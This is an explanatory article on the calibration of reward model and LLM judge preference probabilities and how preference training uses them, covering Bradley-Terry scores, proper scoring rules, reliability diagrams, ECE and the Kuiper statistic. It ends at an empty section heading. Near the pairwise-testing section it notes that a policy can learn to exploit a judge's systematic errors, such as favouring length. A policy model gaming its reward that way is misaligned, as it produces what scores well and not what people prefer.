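# Are reward model and judge probabilities calibrated enough to train on?

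## What a preference probability is and where training uses it

Preference learning trains a language model on comparisons. People, or models standing in for them, pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the language model more likely to write responses like the ones they picked. Many methods also need a preference probability, which is the chance that a person drawn from a stated population prefers response A to response B for a given prompt. Polling people about every pair is impractical, so a second model usually estimates this probability, and its estimate can be wrong.

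Suppose a user asks for the monthly payment on a loan. Response A walks through the calculation in a friendly tone, and Response B gives a figure and one line of working. A hundred people read both, and 60 prefer A. A language model then compares the same two responses and outputs a probability of 0.97 for A. The model favors the same response as the majority, but its probability is much higher than the observed share. With 100 votes, the standard error of that share is about five percentage points, so the share in the wider population could well be 0.52 or 0.68, but not 0.97. How much this gap matters depends on what the model's probability was supposed to mean and how training uses it.

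### The models and the Bradley-Terry formula

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, the reinforcement learning term for any rule that chooses actions. Here, each action is a response. Before preference training begins, engineers freeze a copy of the policy to serve as the reference policy. Training then raises the probability of responses that score well and penalises drift away from the reference policy. The penalty is the KL divergence, which is the average, over responses the policy writes, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response is under the policy than under the reference. The KL strength, a coefficient usually written β, sets how heavily training penalises a given amount of drift. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the scores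 are accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

Several kinds of model can produce these scores and probabilities. A reward model reads a prompt and one response and outputs a single score. It is usually a language model with a small added layer that turns the model's final internal state into one number, as Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A pairwise ranker reads both responses together and outputs a preference for one of them. A judge is a general language model instructed to compare two responses, sometimes with extra training for the job. Judges normally write a verdict, but they can also provide a probability. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the common method, which exponentiates the raw scores that the judge gives to the answer tokens "A" and "B", then divides each result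 by the sum of the two.

A reward model scores one response at a time, so something has to turn two scores into a probability. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is a close relative of the Elo ratings of chess players. For a prompt $x$ and scores $r$,

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

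The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. Inverting the formula shows that this difference equals the log-odds of the preference, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. The difference is 0.41 for a 60% preference and 3.48 for a 97% preference.

The Bradley-Terry formula makes a strong assumption about people's preferences. If 60% prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, then about 78% must prefer A to C, because the formula multiplies the odds (1.5 times 2.33 is 3.5, or 3.5 to 1), as Zhang and Ranganath (2025) point out in *Preference learning made easy*. Real preferences don't have to follow this rule. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) construct a population of three equally common types of people. Each type cares about a different pair among three responses and is indifferent about the other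 pairs. Together, they prefer the second response to the first, the first to the third, and the third to the second, each time by two to one. No set of three scores can reproduce this cycle, but a pairwise ranker can, because it doesn't have to give each response its own score.

Even when preferences aren't circular, data pooled from many users may not fit a Bradley-Terry model. If each user follows one with personal scores, every comparison in the pooled data comes from a mixture of those models, as *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes. Such a mixture is generally not a Bradley-Terry model.

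### Share, majority, correctness

The preference probability defined at the start of this section is a population share. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) state explicitly in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the randomness comes from which person is chosen to answer. If a randomly chosen person sees the two loan responses, the chance that they choose A is about 0.60.

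The share of people who choose A doesn't measure how strongly anyone prefers it. A share of 0.60 can come from sixty people who would always choose A and forty who would always choose B, or from a hundred people who each choose A six times out of ten. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) similarly stress in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that infinitely many mixtures of opinion fit the same shares once the annotators' identities are removed. The Bradley-Terry formula converts a share of 0.60 into a reward gap of 0.41, which is easy to mistake for a measure of how much better A is.

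Someone might instead read the number as the chance, given the votes, that more than half of the population prefers A. That chance depends on how many people voted. If we treat every share as equally likely before seeing any votes, 60 votes for A out of 100 give about a 0.98 chance that A has the majority. Six votes out of ten give the same estimated share but only a 0.73 chance of a majority, and 600 out of 1,000 make a majority practically certain.

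The number might instead mean the chance that A is objectively correct. Suppose response A is friendly but contains an arithmetic error, and B's figure is right. Anyone who checks the arithmetic will put the chance that A is correct at zero, regardless of the 60 votes.

The right probability for this pair is therefore 0.60 as a population share, 0.98 as the chance of a majority, and 0 as the chance of correctness. The judge's 0.97 is 37 points too high for the first, 1 point too low for the second, and 97 points too high for the third.

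The gap between share and majority is also large in real data. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) used a dataset with 100 human votes per item on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The dataset's makers had picked items on which earlier annotators were split. Baan and colleagues considered an ideal classifier that outputs the exact vote shares. Its top answer always matches the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%. Scored against majority labels, it had an expected calibration error (roughly, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency) of 0.25. An ordinary fine-tuned classifier, which was wrong about a quarter of the time, had a lower error of 0.14. The ideal classifier does worse on this test because its probabilities are vote shares, and the test compares them with how often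 its top answer matches the majority label.

Vote shares often err in the opposite direction from the loan example, understating the probability that the leading answer is correct. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, treated the vote share as that probability in 39 datasets where crowds had labelled items with known answers. The shares were underconfident, with an average calibration error of about 12 percentage points. A small calculation shows why. Suppose ten annotators work independently, each right 70% of the time, on a question with two equally likely answers. If they split six to four, the chance that the six are right is 0.84, well above 0.60. More independent votes split in the same proportion would be stronger evidence, but the share would still be 0.60. The calculation assumes that annotators are right more often than wrong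 and that their errors are independent. Neither assumption holds when annotators all favour the same friendly tone.

Which of these numbers a model learns depends mostly on its labels. Given enough data and flexibility, a reward model fitted by maximum likelihood learns the frequency with which its labels favour A for pairs of that kind. If each label is one random person's vote, the frequency is 0.60. If each label is the majority verdict of a large panel, the frequency is close to 1, because nearly every such panel would favour A. If the labels come from checking the sums, it is 0. The architecture and the loss can be identical in all of these cases. Lambert notes that some researchers train ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. The output of such a model has the same form as a preference probability, but it estimates how likely A is to be the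 correct solution.

Judge probabilities are harder to interpret, because an off-the-shelf judge may never have been trained on comparisons with known vote shares. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) distinguish two things a language model's token probabilities might be used for, estimating a distribution and predicting the best answer. Their example is a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Always guessing heads is right 60% of the time, while guessing heads on a random 60% of tosses is right only 52% of the time. Rewarding a model for correct guesses therefore pushes it towards putting all its probability on heads, so its output no longer shows the true probability of 0.60. By the same logic, a judge trained to give correct verdicts could put 0.97 on the token "A" for a pair that splits people 60 to 40 and still be doing what it was trained to do. Li and colleagues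 similarly object that training judges on single verdicts collapses the spread of opinion into the majority label, which makes a 50/50 split, an 80/20 split and a settled fact hard to tell apart.

The training objectives are much less ambiguous than the models about what a preference probability means. They assume it is the share of people who prefer one response to the other. Munos and colleagues define preference as the probability that a randomly chosen human prefers one response to the other, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues take an average over humans, and Rafailov and colleagues treat their comparisons as samples from a "human preference distribution" of Bradley-Terry form. Under all three, the correct probability for the loan pair is 0.60. A judge that correctly identified the majority choice and gave it a probability of 1 would therefore be overconfident on every pair where people disagree.

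The share also depends on whose votes are counted, which varies between papers. Li and colleagues wanted ten votes per pair and found that most existing datasets had too few, so they collected votes from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompting it each time with a randomly chosen persona. A judge could match those shares closely and still poorly predict the shares among the people who will use the finished model.

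### Ranking, log-odds, win rate

Some uses of a preference probability depend only on which response it favors, not on how strongly. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n responses, a reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring response is selected. Rescaling the scores doesn't change the selection as long as their order stays the same. Hard labels also discard the strength of the preference. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy on pairs marked "chosen" and "rejected" without building a separate reward model. If a judge marks the pairs, outputs of 0.60 and 0.97 produce the same label. Lambert reports that most teams reduce annotators' graded ratings to chosen and rejected. Meta used the strength of preference as a margin when it trained the reward model for Llama 2, then dropped the margin for Llama 3 after its benefit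 shrank with scale.

Hard labels can lose the share of people who prefer A, depending on where the labels come from. If randomly chosen people label the loan pair a hundred times, about 60 records will have A chosen and 40 will have B chosen, so the dataset preserves the share even though no single record does. If the labels instead come from thresholding a judge's output at 0.5, all hundred records will have A chosen and the share is lost.

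The remaining uses keep the size, and one formula covers most of them. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write the goal of training as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where the policy $\pi$ writes the response $y$, an opponent model writes $y'$, and $\Psi$ is a function that never decreases. The choice of $\Psi$ settles the scale on which the preference probability enters.

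If $\Psi$ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the formula has the same solution as reward maximisation with a KL penalty, and as DPO. A reward model works on this log-odds scale even if nobody reads its scores as probabilities. Soft-label DPO also uses this scale. It replaces the chosen-or-rejected label with a probability, so a pair labelled 0.60 counts 60% as a win for A and 40% as a win for B, and the policy learns a gap between the responses that corresponds to the log-odds of the label. Log-odds have no upper limit and stretch differences between probabilities near 0 or 1, so moving from 0.97 to 0.99 adds slightly more log-odds than moving from 0.50 to 0.75.

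If $\Psi$ leaves the probability unchanged, training maximises a win rate, which is the preference probability averaged over the opponent's responses and over prompts. Identity preference optimization (IPO), introduced by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, does this against a fixed opponent. In self-play, the opponent is the policy itself or a related policy. The Nash learning method of Munos and colleagues looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, and uses the output of a pairwise preference model directly as the reward. Because the win rate is an average, any single probability has a limited effect on it. If the opponent has ten equally likely responses to a prompt and the model outputs 0.97 instead of 0.60 against one of them, the estimated win rate on that prompt rises by 0.037.

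The loan pair looks like this on each scale:

| What training uses | Methods | Crowd's 0.60 becomes | Judge's 0.97 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking only | best-of-n selection, hard labels from a judge | A over B | A over B |
| Log-odds | reward maximisation, soft-label DPO | 0.41 | 3.48 |
| Probability, averaged into a win rate | IPO, self-play, Nash learning | 0.60 | 0.97 |

Every row puts A ahead, and in one idealised case only that ranking matters, not the scale. Zhang and Ranganath consider ways of evaluating a policy that respect both which responses people prefer and how often each response occurs. They prove that every such evaluation is a win rate, up to an increasing function applied to each probability before averaging. Log-odds and plain probability are two choices of that function. Zhang and Ranganath also show that under the Bradley-Terry assumption, with no KL penalty,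 every choice gives the same best policy. In that case, a judge's overconfidence would not change the best policy as long as the judge ranked the responses correctly.

Actual training includes a KL penalty, so the size of the reward gap matters. The policy moves toward a response only until further drift would add more penalty than reward, so at the same β a gap of 3.48 moves it much further than a gap of 0.41. The judge in the example picks the right response of the two, but its probability is off by 0.37 as an entry in a win rate and by a factor of more than eight as a difference in reward. Whether its probabilities are calibrated enough to train on therefore depends on which of these uses the training makes of them.

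## How calibration is measured

One vote can't confirm or refute a preference probability of 0.60, because the voter has to pick either A or B. Researchers therefore gather all the pairs to which a model gave about 0.60, measure how often A won, and do the same for the model's other probabilities. If the win rates match the probabilities, the model is calibrated. Weather forecasters faced the same problem much earlier, since a day with a 60% chance of rain ends up either wet or dry. They developed most of the scores and diagrams that researchers now apply to reward models and judges.

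### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A bad scoring system can distort forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that forecasters often find it easier to work out what will score well than what the weather will be. His remedy, the Brier score, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his original scores are twice the modern ones. On that scale, his ten example forecasts, three of which were for rainy days, scored 0.19, while answering 30% every day would have scored 0.42.

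To see why the score rewards honesty, suppose a share $p$ of people prefer A and a model states $q$. The expected score on one randomly chosen person's vote is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The first term on the right comes from disagreement among people, and no model can reduce it. The second is zero only when $q$ equals $p$, so a model minimizes its expected score by predicting the true share. For the loan pair, where 60% prefer A, the expected score is 0.24 for a prediction of 0.60 and 0.377 for 0.97. Even a prediction of 0.50, which favors neither option, does better than 0.97, with an expected score of 0.25.

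The logarithmic score, or log loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. Stating the true share again gives the lowest expected loss. On the loan pair, the expected loss is 0.673 for a stated probability of 0.60, 0.693 for 0.50 and 1.42 for 0.97. The Brier score for a single vote is at most 1, but log loss has no upper limit, and a model that gives A a probability of 1 has an infinite loss if one voter picks B.

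These are averages, and luck dominates them in small samples. On a single vote about the loan pair, a prediction of 0.97 scores better than 0.60 whenever the voter picks A, which happens 60% of the time. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) introduces the same problem with soccer tournaments. Members of a mathematics department submit probabilities for every match, and both luck and skill affect which of them wins.

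Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if reporting your true belief is the only way to get the best expected score. The Brier and logarithmic scores both qualify. Crediting a forecaster with the probability they gave to the actual outcome does not. On the loan pair, that rule gives a higher average score to 1.00 than to an honest 0.60, just as always guessing heads scores well with Wagner and Abend's biased coin. Accuracy doesn't penalize an honest probability, but it doesn't require one either, since 0.60 and 0.97 both count as a verdict for A. Li and colleagues point out that under any strictly proper score, a judge that outputs only 0 or 1 does worse than one that outputs the true shares, as long as people disagree about some of the pairs.

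The choice between the Brier score and log loss matters for training. Gneiting and Raftery describe how a proper score adds up the losses of imaginary users who each act at a different probability threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while log loss weights a threshold $t$ by $1/(t(1-t))$, so 0.99 counts about 25 times as much as 0.50. This weight is also the slope of the log-odds at $t$. Log loss is therefore the more relevant test when training converts the probability into log-odds, and the Brier score is more relevant when training averages it into a win rate.

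### Reliability diagrams and Murphy's decomposition

A single score combines calibration with other qualities of a forecast, so researchers use a reliability diagram to look at calibration alone. They sort pairs into bins by stated probability, then plot the observed frequency in each bin against the average stated probability. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. An overconfident model's curve is flatter than the diagonal, because events rated very likely happen less often than stated and events rated very unlikely happen more often. Brier published an early version as a table of 85 rain forecasts. When forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time.

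*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) has a similar table for a language model judge. It compares the judge's token probabilities on 490 pairs with how often A won:

| Range of stated probability | Average stated probability for A | Observed win rate of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
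| 0.8–1.0 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

The top and bottom rows show severe overconfidence. The middle rows jump around, perhaps because few pairs fell there.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into parts that correspond to this diagram. Suppose a model uses only a few distinct probabilities. It states $P_k$ on $n_k$ of the $N$ pairs, A wins a fraction $o_k$ of those, and A wins a fraction $\bar o$ of all pairs. Then

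$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(P_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Reliability is the squared distance from the diagonal, so despite its name, a smaller value is better. Resolution measures how much the observed frequencies differ between groups. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate $\bar o$, the overall frequency with which A wins.

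For example, suppose A is always the response from the newer of two language models. A judge gives A a 0.9 probability of winning on half the pairs, and A wins 70% of them. On the other half, the judge gives A 0.6, and A wins 60%. The base rate, A's win rate over all pairs, is 0.65.

| Component | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | ½(0.9 − 0.7)² + ½(0.6 − 0.6)² | 0.0200 |
| Resolution | ½(0.7 − 0.65)² + ½(0.6 − 0.65)² | 0.0025 |
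| Uncertainty | 0.65 × 0.35 | 0.2275 |
| Brier score | 0.0200 − 0.0025 + 0.2275 | 0.2450 |

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a simpler way to get these numbers. Replacing each stated probability with its observed frequency, so that 0.9 becomes 0.7, lowers the Brier score from 0.245 to 0.225. This drop of 0.02 is the reliability term. Then replacing every probability with the base rate, 0.65, raises the score to 0.2275, and this rise of 0.0025 is the resolution. Reliability is how much perfect recalibration would lower the score, and resolution is how much telling some pairs from others lowers it. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every proper score, including log loss, can be decomposed in the same way.

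Always answering 0.65 is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score of 0.2275 beats the judge's 0.245. But it can't distinguish clear wins for A from close pairs. The judge's probabilities contain a little of that information, but its overconfidence at 0.9 worsens its Brier score by more than the information improves it. Log loss penalizes the same judge more heavily. The judge's log loss is 0.719, worse than the 0.693 it would get by answering 0.50 every time.

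*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposes maximising "sharpness subject to calibration", a standard way to rule out forecasts that are calibrated but uninformative. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of what happens, which for preferences means how far the probabilities are from 0.5. The loan judge's 0.97 is sharp, but sharpness counts in a model's favour only after the model has passed the calibration test. In a simulation of 10,000 forecasts, Gneiting and colleagues compared an ideal forecaster with one who ignored current conditions and always issued the long-run distribution. A standard calibration check, which looks at where outcomes fall within the forecast distributions, couldn't distinguish the two.

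### Expected calibration error and the Kuiper statistic

The usual summary in machine learning is the expected calibration error (ECE). It uses the same gaps as Murphy's reliability term but takes their absolute size instead of squaring them:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,|P_k - o_k|.$$

In the example above, the ECE is half of 0.20 plus half of zero, or 0.10. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* summarises its table with a plain average of the five gaps, 0.27, which isn't an ECE because it gives a nearly empty bin as much weight as a full one. If almost all the pairs fell in the top and bottom bins, the ECE would be about 0.3 or higher.

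Models rarely output the same probability twice, so researchers have to group similar values into bins, and ECE depends on the bins they choose. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, use bins 0.1 wide and acknowledge this weakness. Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose a judge gives A a 0.62 probability of winning on half the pairs, and A wins 72% of them. On the other half, the judge gives A 0.68, and A wins 58%. A single bin from 0.6 to 0.7 has an average stated probability of 0.65 and a win rate of 65%, so ECE is zero. Bins half as wide separate the two groups, and ECE becomes 0.10.

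Narrow bins can make a calibrated judge look miscalibrated. If every pair has its own bin, the "observed frequency" is a single vote, and a calibrated judge with outputs close to 0.7 would have an ECE of about 0.42. Murphy's decomposition is also uninformative in this case, because the reliability term becomes the whole Brier score (*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, 2026). Even with 1,000 votes spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated judge would have an ECE of about 0.03 by chance.

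When forecasts are binned, Murphy's three terms also no longer add up exactly to the Brier score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe show in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that two more terms are needed when the forecasts within a bin differ. They tested 4,928 forecasts of whether the tropical Pacific's surface would be warmer than usual. The Brier score was 0.19, but with few bins the three usual terms added up to as much as 25% more. Reliability and resolution both tended to grow with the number of bins, so neither can be compared between papers that bin differently. Siegert's method of subtracting one score from another avoids the mismatch, but it still needs a way to recalibrate the forecasts.

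One such method doesn't require choosing bins. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) shows how unstable ordinary reliability diagrams are by plotting the same rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with nine, ten and eleven bins. It then replaces the bins with isotonic regression, which finds the curve that best fits the outcomes without ever falling as the stated probability rises. The algorithm sorts the forecasts and merges neighbouring groups whenever the observed frequency would otherwise fall, so the same data always produce the same diagram. The method assumes that higher stated probabilities go with higher frequencies. If the win rates in the middle rows of the judge table really do go down, this diagram can't show it.

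The Kuiper statistic, which Radharapu and colleagues prefer to ECE because they consider it more stable, avoids bins by adding up errors in order. Sort the pairs from the lowest stated probability $q_1$ to the highest $q_n$, and let $y_j$ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Then compute the running total

$$C_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(y_j-q_j)\,w_j, \qquad C_0 = 0.$$

The Kuiper statistic is the largest value of $C_k$ minus the smallest. Noise in individual votes tends to cancel, while a run of errors in the same direction makes $C_k$ drift. If all weights $w_j$ equal 1 and noise is ignored, the statistic is 0.10 for the judge in the worked example, because $C_k$ stays flat over the pairs at 0.6 and then falls steadily over those at 0.9. It is 0.05 for the judge with outputs of 0.62 and 0.68, because $C_k$ rises and then comes back down.

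Radharapu and colleagues set each weight equal to the stated probability, which lowers the first of these figures to 0.09. They score a judge's confidence in its own verdict, and reason that a company would keep the confident verdicts and send the rest to people or a stronger model. The weighting makes less sense for the probability that A wins, because a probability of 0.1 for A is the same claim as 0.9 for B and should count equally.

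The Kuiper statistic and ECE can disagree about which method is better. Radharapu and colleagues tested a Llama 8B judge on JudgeBench, a benchmark of correct and incorrect responses. When the judge stated its confidence in words, the Kuiper statistic was 0.205 and ECE was 0.188. When they instead measured confidence by agreement among ten sampled verdicts, the Kuiper statistic fell to 0.077 but ECE rose slightly, to 0.193. Either the weights or errors that alternate in direction could produce this pattern.

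### Testing on pairs

The order of the two responses in a pair can distort calibration measurements. Many preference datasets store the chosen response first. If a researcher keeps that order, a judge that always gives the first response a probability of 1 will have a perfect Brier score and an ECE of zero. If the researcher randomises the order, both figures rise to 0.5. Li and colleagues included each pair in both orders when they fine-tuned their judges.

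Randomising the order of the two responses exposes position bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose people are evenly split on every pair, and a judge gives a probability of 0.7 to whichever response comes first. Each output is off by 0.2, but the average over both orders is 0.5, which is correct. The results of a test that averages both orders therefore apply only to training that also averages them.

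The choice of which response to call A also affects Murphy's terms. In the worked example, A was always the newer model's response. If a coin flip decides instead, the base rate becomes 0.5. Provided the judge's outputs don't depend on the order, its Brier score stays at 0.245 and its reliability at 0.02, but uncertainty rises to 0.25 and resolution rises tenfold, from 0.0025 to 0.025. Resolution rises because the base rate no longer reflects how often the newer model wins, so the judge's ability to predict this now counts as resolution.

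The labels can be single votes or majority votes. Suppose a judge outputs 0.7 on pairs where 70% of people prefer A. Against single votes from randomly chosen people, it is perfectly calibrated. If each label is a majority vote, A wins 78% of the time with three voters and 92% with eleven, so the judge looks more underconfident as the panel grows. The same effect gave the ideal classifier of Baan and colleagues a poor score.

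Scoring against the vote share on each pair avoids this, but small panels add noise. Li and colleagues measure the squared gap between a judge's output and the share among ten simulated votes. If the true split on a pair is 60/40, a judge that output exactly 0.60 would still have an expected squared gap of 0.024 because of sampling noise.

Many benchmarks pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and have no human votes, so they test correctness rather than the share of people who prefer a response. Radharapu and colleagues measure both separately, using a dataset with a section for each. The stated confidence of their Qwen 32B judge had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.108 on correctness and 0.194 on human preferences.

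An overconfident judge can look well calibrated on an easy benchmark. If a judge is 97% sure of every verdict and the pairs are so easy that it gets 97% of them right, it is calibrated on that benchmark. Radharapu and colleagues saw something close to this with a Llama 8B judge fine-tuned to reason before giving a verdict. The expected calibration error (ECE) of its stated confidence was 0.007 on RewardBench, where most judges do well, and 0.263 on the harder JudgeBench.

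Sample size limits what any of these tests can detect. A bin of 100 votes has a standard error of about 0.05, so a 95% interval extends about ten percentage points in each direction. Halving that interval takes 400 votes. Pairs that share a prompt aren't independent, so a thousand pairs from 80 prompts carry less information than a thousand pairs from a thousand prompts. *OSCAR* (2026), which compares methods of predicting human votes from judges' verdicts on 80 prompts, therefore resamples whole prompts. Comparing two methods on the same prompts is much more precise than measuring either one alone. In *OSCAR*, the baseline's log loss was 0.569, with an interval that reached down to 0.533. The difference between the baseline and another method was only 0.008, but its interval stayed above zero, with a lower end of 0.002.

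Errors in opposite directions can cancel out even in a large, representative sample. Suppose half the pairs are about coding and half about personal advice, and a judge gives A a 0.7 probability of winning every pair. If A wins 90% of the coding pairs and 50% of the advice pairs, it wins 70% overall, so ECE is zero even though every output is off by 0.2 for its type of pair. Gneiting and colleagues describe a more elaborate case, which they credit to the meteorologist Thomas Hamill. A master forecaster assigns each forecast to one of three students at random. Each student's forecasts are wrong in a particular way, but the errors nearly cancel, so the combined record passes the usual check.

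Errors of this kind matter to training because a policy can learn to exploit them. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) defines calibration against a target human population, then argues that the effect of a judge's errors on the estimated reward depends on how they correlate with the features that determine the reward. If a judge overrates long responses on some pairs and underrates them on others, the errors may largely cancel in the fitted reward, but if it overrates them throughout, the reward will favour length even if the judge's average calibration looks good. Researchers can check for this by drawing separate reliability diagrams for different topics, length differences and levels of disagreement, though each diagram then has fewer votes.

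Dividing the data by how much annotators disagree is especially useful. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared models' scores with human ratings on 500 pairs. For Llama-3.1-70B, the rank correlation was 0.43 on all the pairs and 0.26 on the 60% where annotators disagreed most. Rank correlation doesn't measure calibration, and it may be lower on contested pairs partly because their average ratings span a narrower range. Still, the overall figure alone would have hidden how much weaker the scores were where people disagreed.

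### More than two responses

A reward model can score any number of responses, so there are several kinds of calibration. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) defines them for models that assign a probability to every possible ranking. In pairwise calibration, the model's probability that one response ranks above another matches how often it does. In top-1 calibration, the probabilities of each response ranking first match how often each does. In full-ranking calibration, the probabilities of all the complete orderings match how often each occurs.

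Full-ranking calibration implies the other two, because adding up the right orderings gives the probability of any pairwise result or any winner. The reverse doesn't hold, and pairwise and top-1 calibration don't imply each other. Thies and colleagues prove this with small examples. Suppose that all six orderings of three responses are equally common in reality, so each response beats each other one half the time and comes first a third of the time. Two models make different mistakes:

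| Ordering | True frequency | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 |

Model 1 correctly gives each response a 1/2 chance of winning any pairwise comparison, but it gives the three responses 5/12, 2/12 and 5/12 chances of coming first, when each should have 1/3. Model 2 correctly gives each response a 1/3 chance of coming first, but it gives response 1 a 2/3 chance of beating response 2 instead of 1/2.

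Calibration on full rankings is hard to test directly. Five responses have 120 possible orderings, so most of the probabilities are tiny, and so are the gaps between them and the observed frequencies. Thies and colleagues warn that ECE then approaches zero almost regardless of how good the model is. They recommend testing pairs first. If ECE is above about 0.1 on pairs, the model can't be calibrated on longer rankings.

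The pairwise test is usually the relevant one for preference training, because most objectives use the probability that one response beats another. Published tests don't always measure this. For example, Thies and colleagues tested reward models on RewardBench 2, where the model has to identify the one correct response out of four, so their results measure top-1 calibration on questions of correctness.

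## Probabilities from reward models and pairwise rankers

A reward model scores each response separately, so its probability for a pair comes from the gap between two scores. If it gives the loan responses 2.1 and 1.7, the Bradley-Terry formula converts the 0.4 gap to a 60% chance that a person prefers A. If it gives them 21 and 17, the formula returns 98%. Both sets of scores rank A first, but the probability is accurate only if training gave the scores the right scale.

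### How votes set the scale

Reward models usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which is log loss applied to the recorded votes. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer A and the model's score gap is $d$. The expected loss on one random person's vote, and its slope, are

$$L(d) = -p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big), \qquad \frac{dL}{dd} = \sigma(d) - p.$$

When the model's probability $\sigma(d)$ is above the true share $p$, the slope is positive and training narrows the gap $d$, whereas training widens the gap if $\sigma(d)$ is below $p$. The gap stops changing when $\sigma(d)=p$, which for the loan pair happens at $d=0.41$.

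Most preference datasets have only one vote per pair, so the model has to learn what share of people would prefer each response from pairs that resemble each other. If it treats a thousand pairs alike and the friendlier response wins 600 of them, the reward gap settles near 0.41 for all of them. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) argues that preference strength is hard to learn from choices alone because learning it depends on how well the model generalises from one comparison to another.

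A weaker guarantee holds even for a model too simple to get each pair right. Most reward models end in a linear layer, so training can stretch or shrink every gap by the same factor. Once training has converged, no such change lowers the loss, which implies

$$\sum_i \big(\sigma(d_i) - y_i\big)\,d_i = 0,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if A won pair $i$ and 0 otherwise. For a model that was overconfident throughout, this sum would be positive. A converged model therefore can't be overconfident across the board on its own training data, though it can be on new pairs.

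*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports an early calibration test of reward models at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with language models and picked the more helpful of two responses at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one. Bai and colleagues held back 35% of the comparisons and plotted how often the higher-scoring response had won against the size of the score gap. If the scores were perfectly calibrated, the points would follow the logistic curve, and the higher-scoring response would win 73% of the time at a gap of 1 and 88% at a gap of 2. A model trained and tested on helpfulness data followed the curve closely, while one trained and tested on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident.

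The conditions favoured good calibration. Bai and colleagues typically trained the model on each vote only once. The test votes also came from the same crowdworkers as the training votes, and early in the project about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. Crowdworkers and Anthropic's own researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, so a model calibrated to the crowdworkers' votes could be badly calibrated to the researchers' votes.

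The good calibration also didn't extend to very high scores. Bai and colleagues split their data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then used one to train a policy and the other to score that policy independently. The two models agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher rewards. Bai and colleagues therefore trust the scores to predict human preference only within the range their calibration test covered.

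### What distorts the scale

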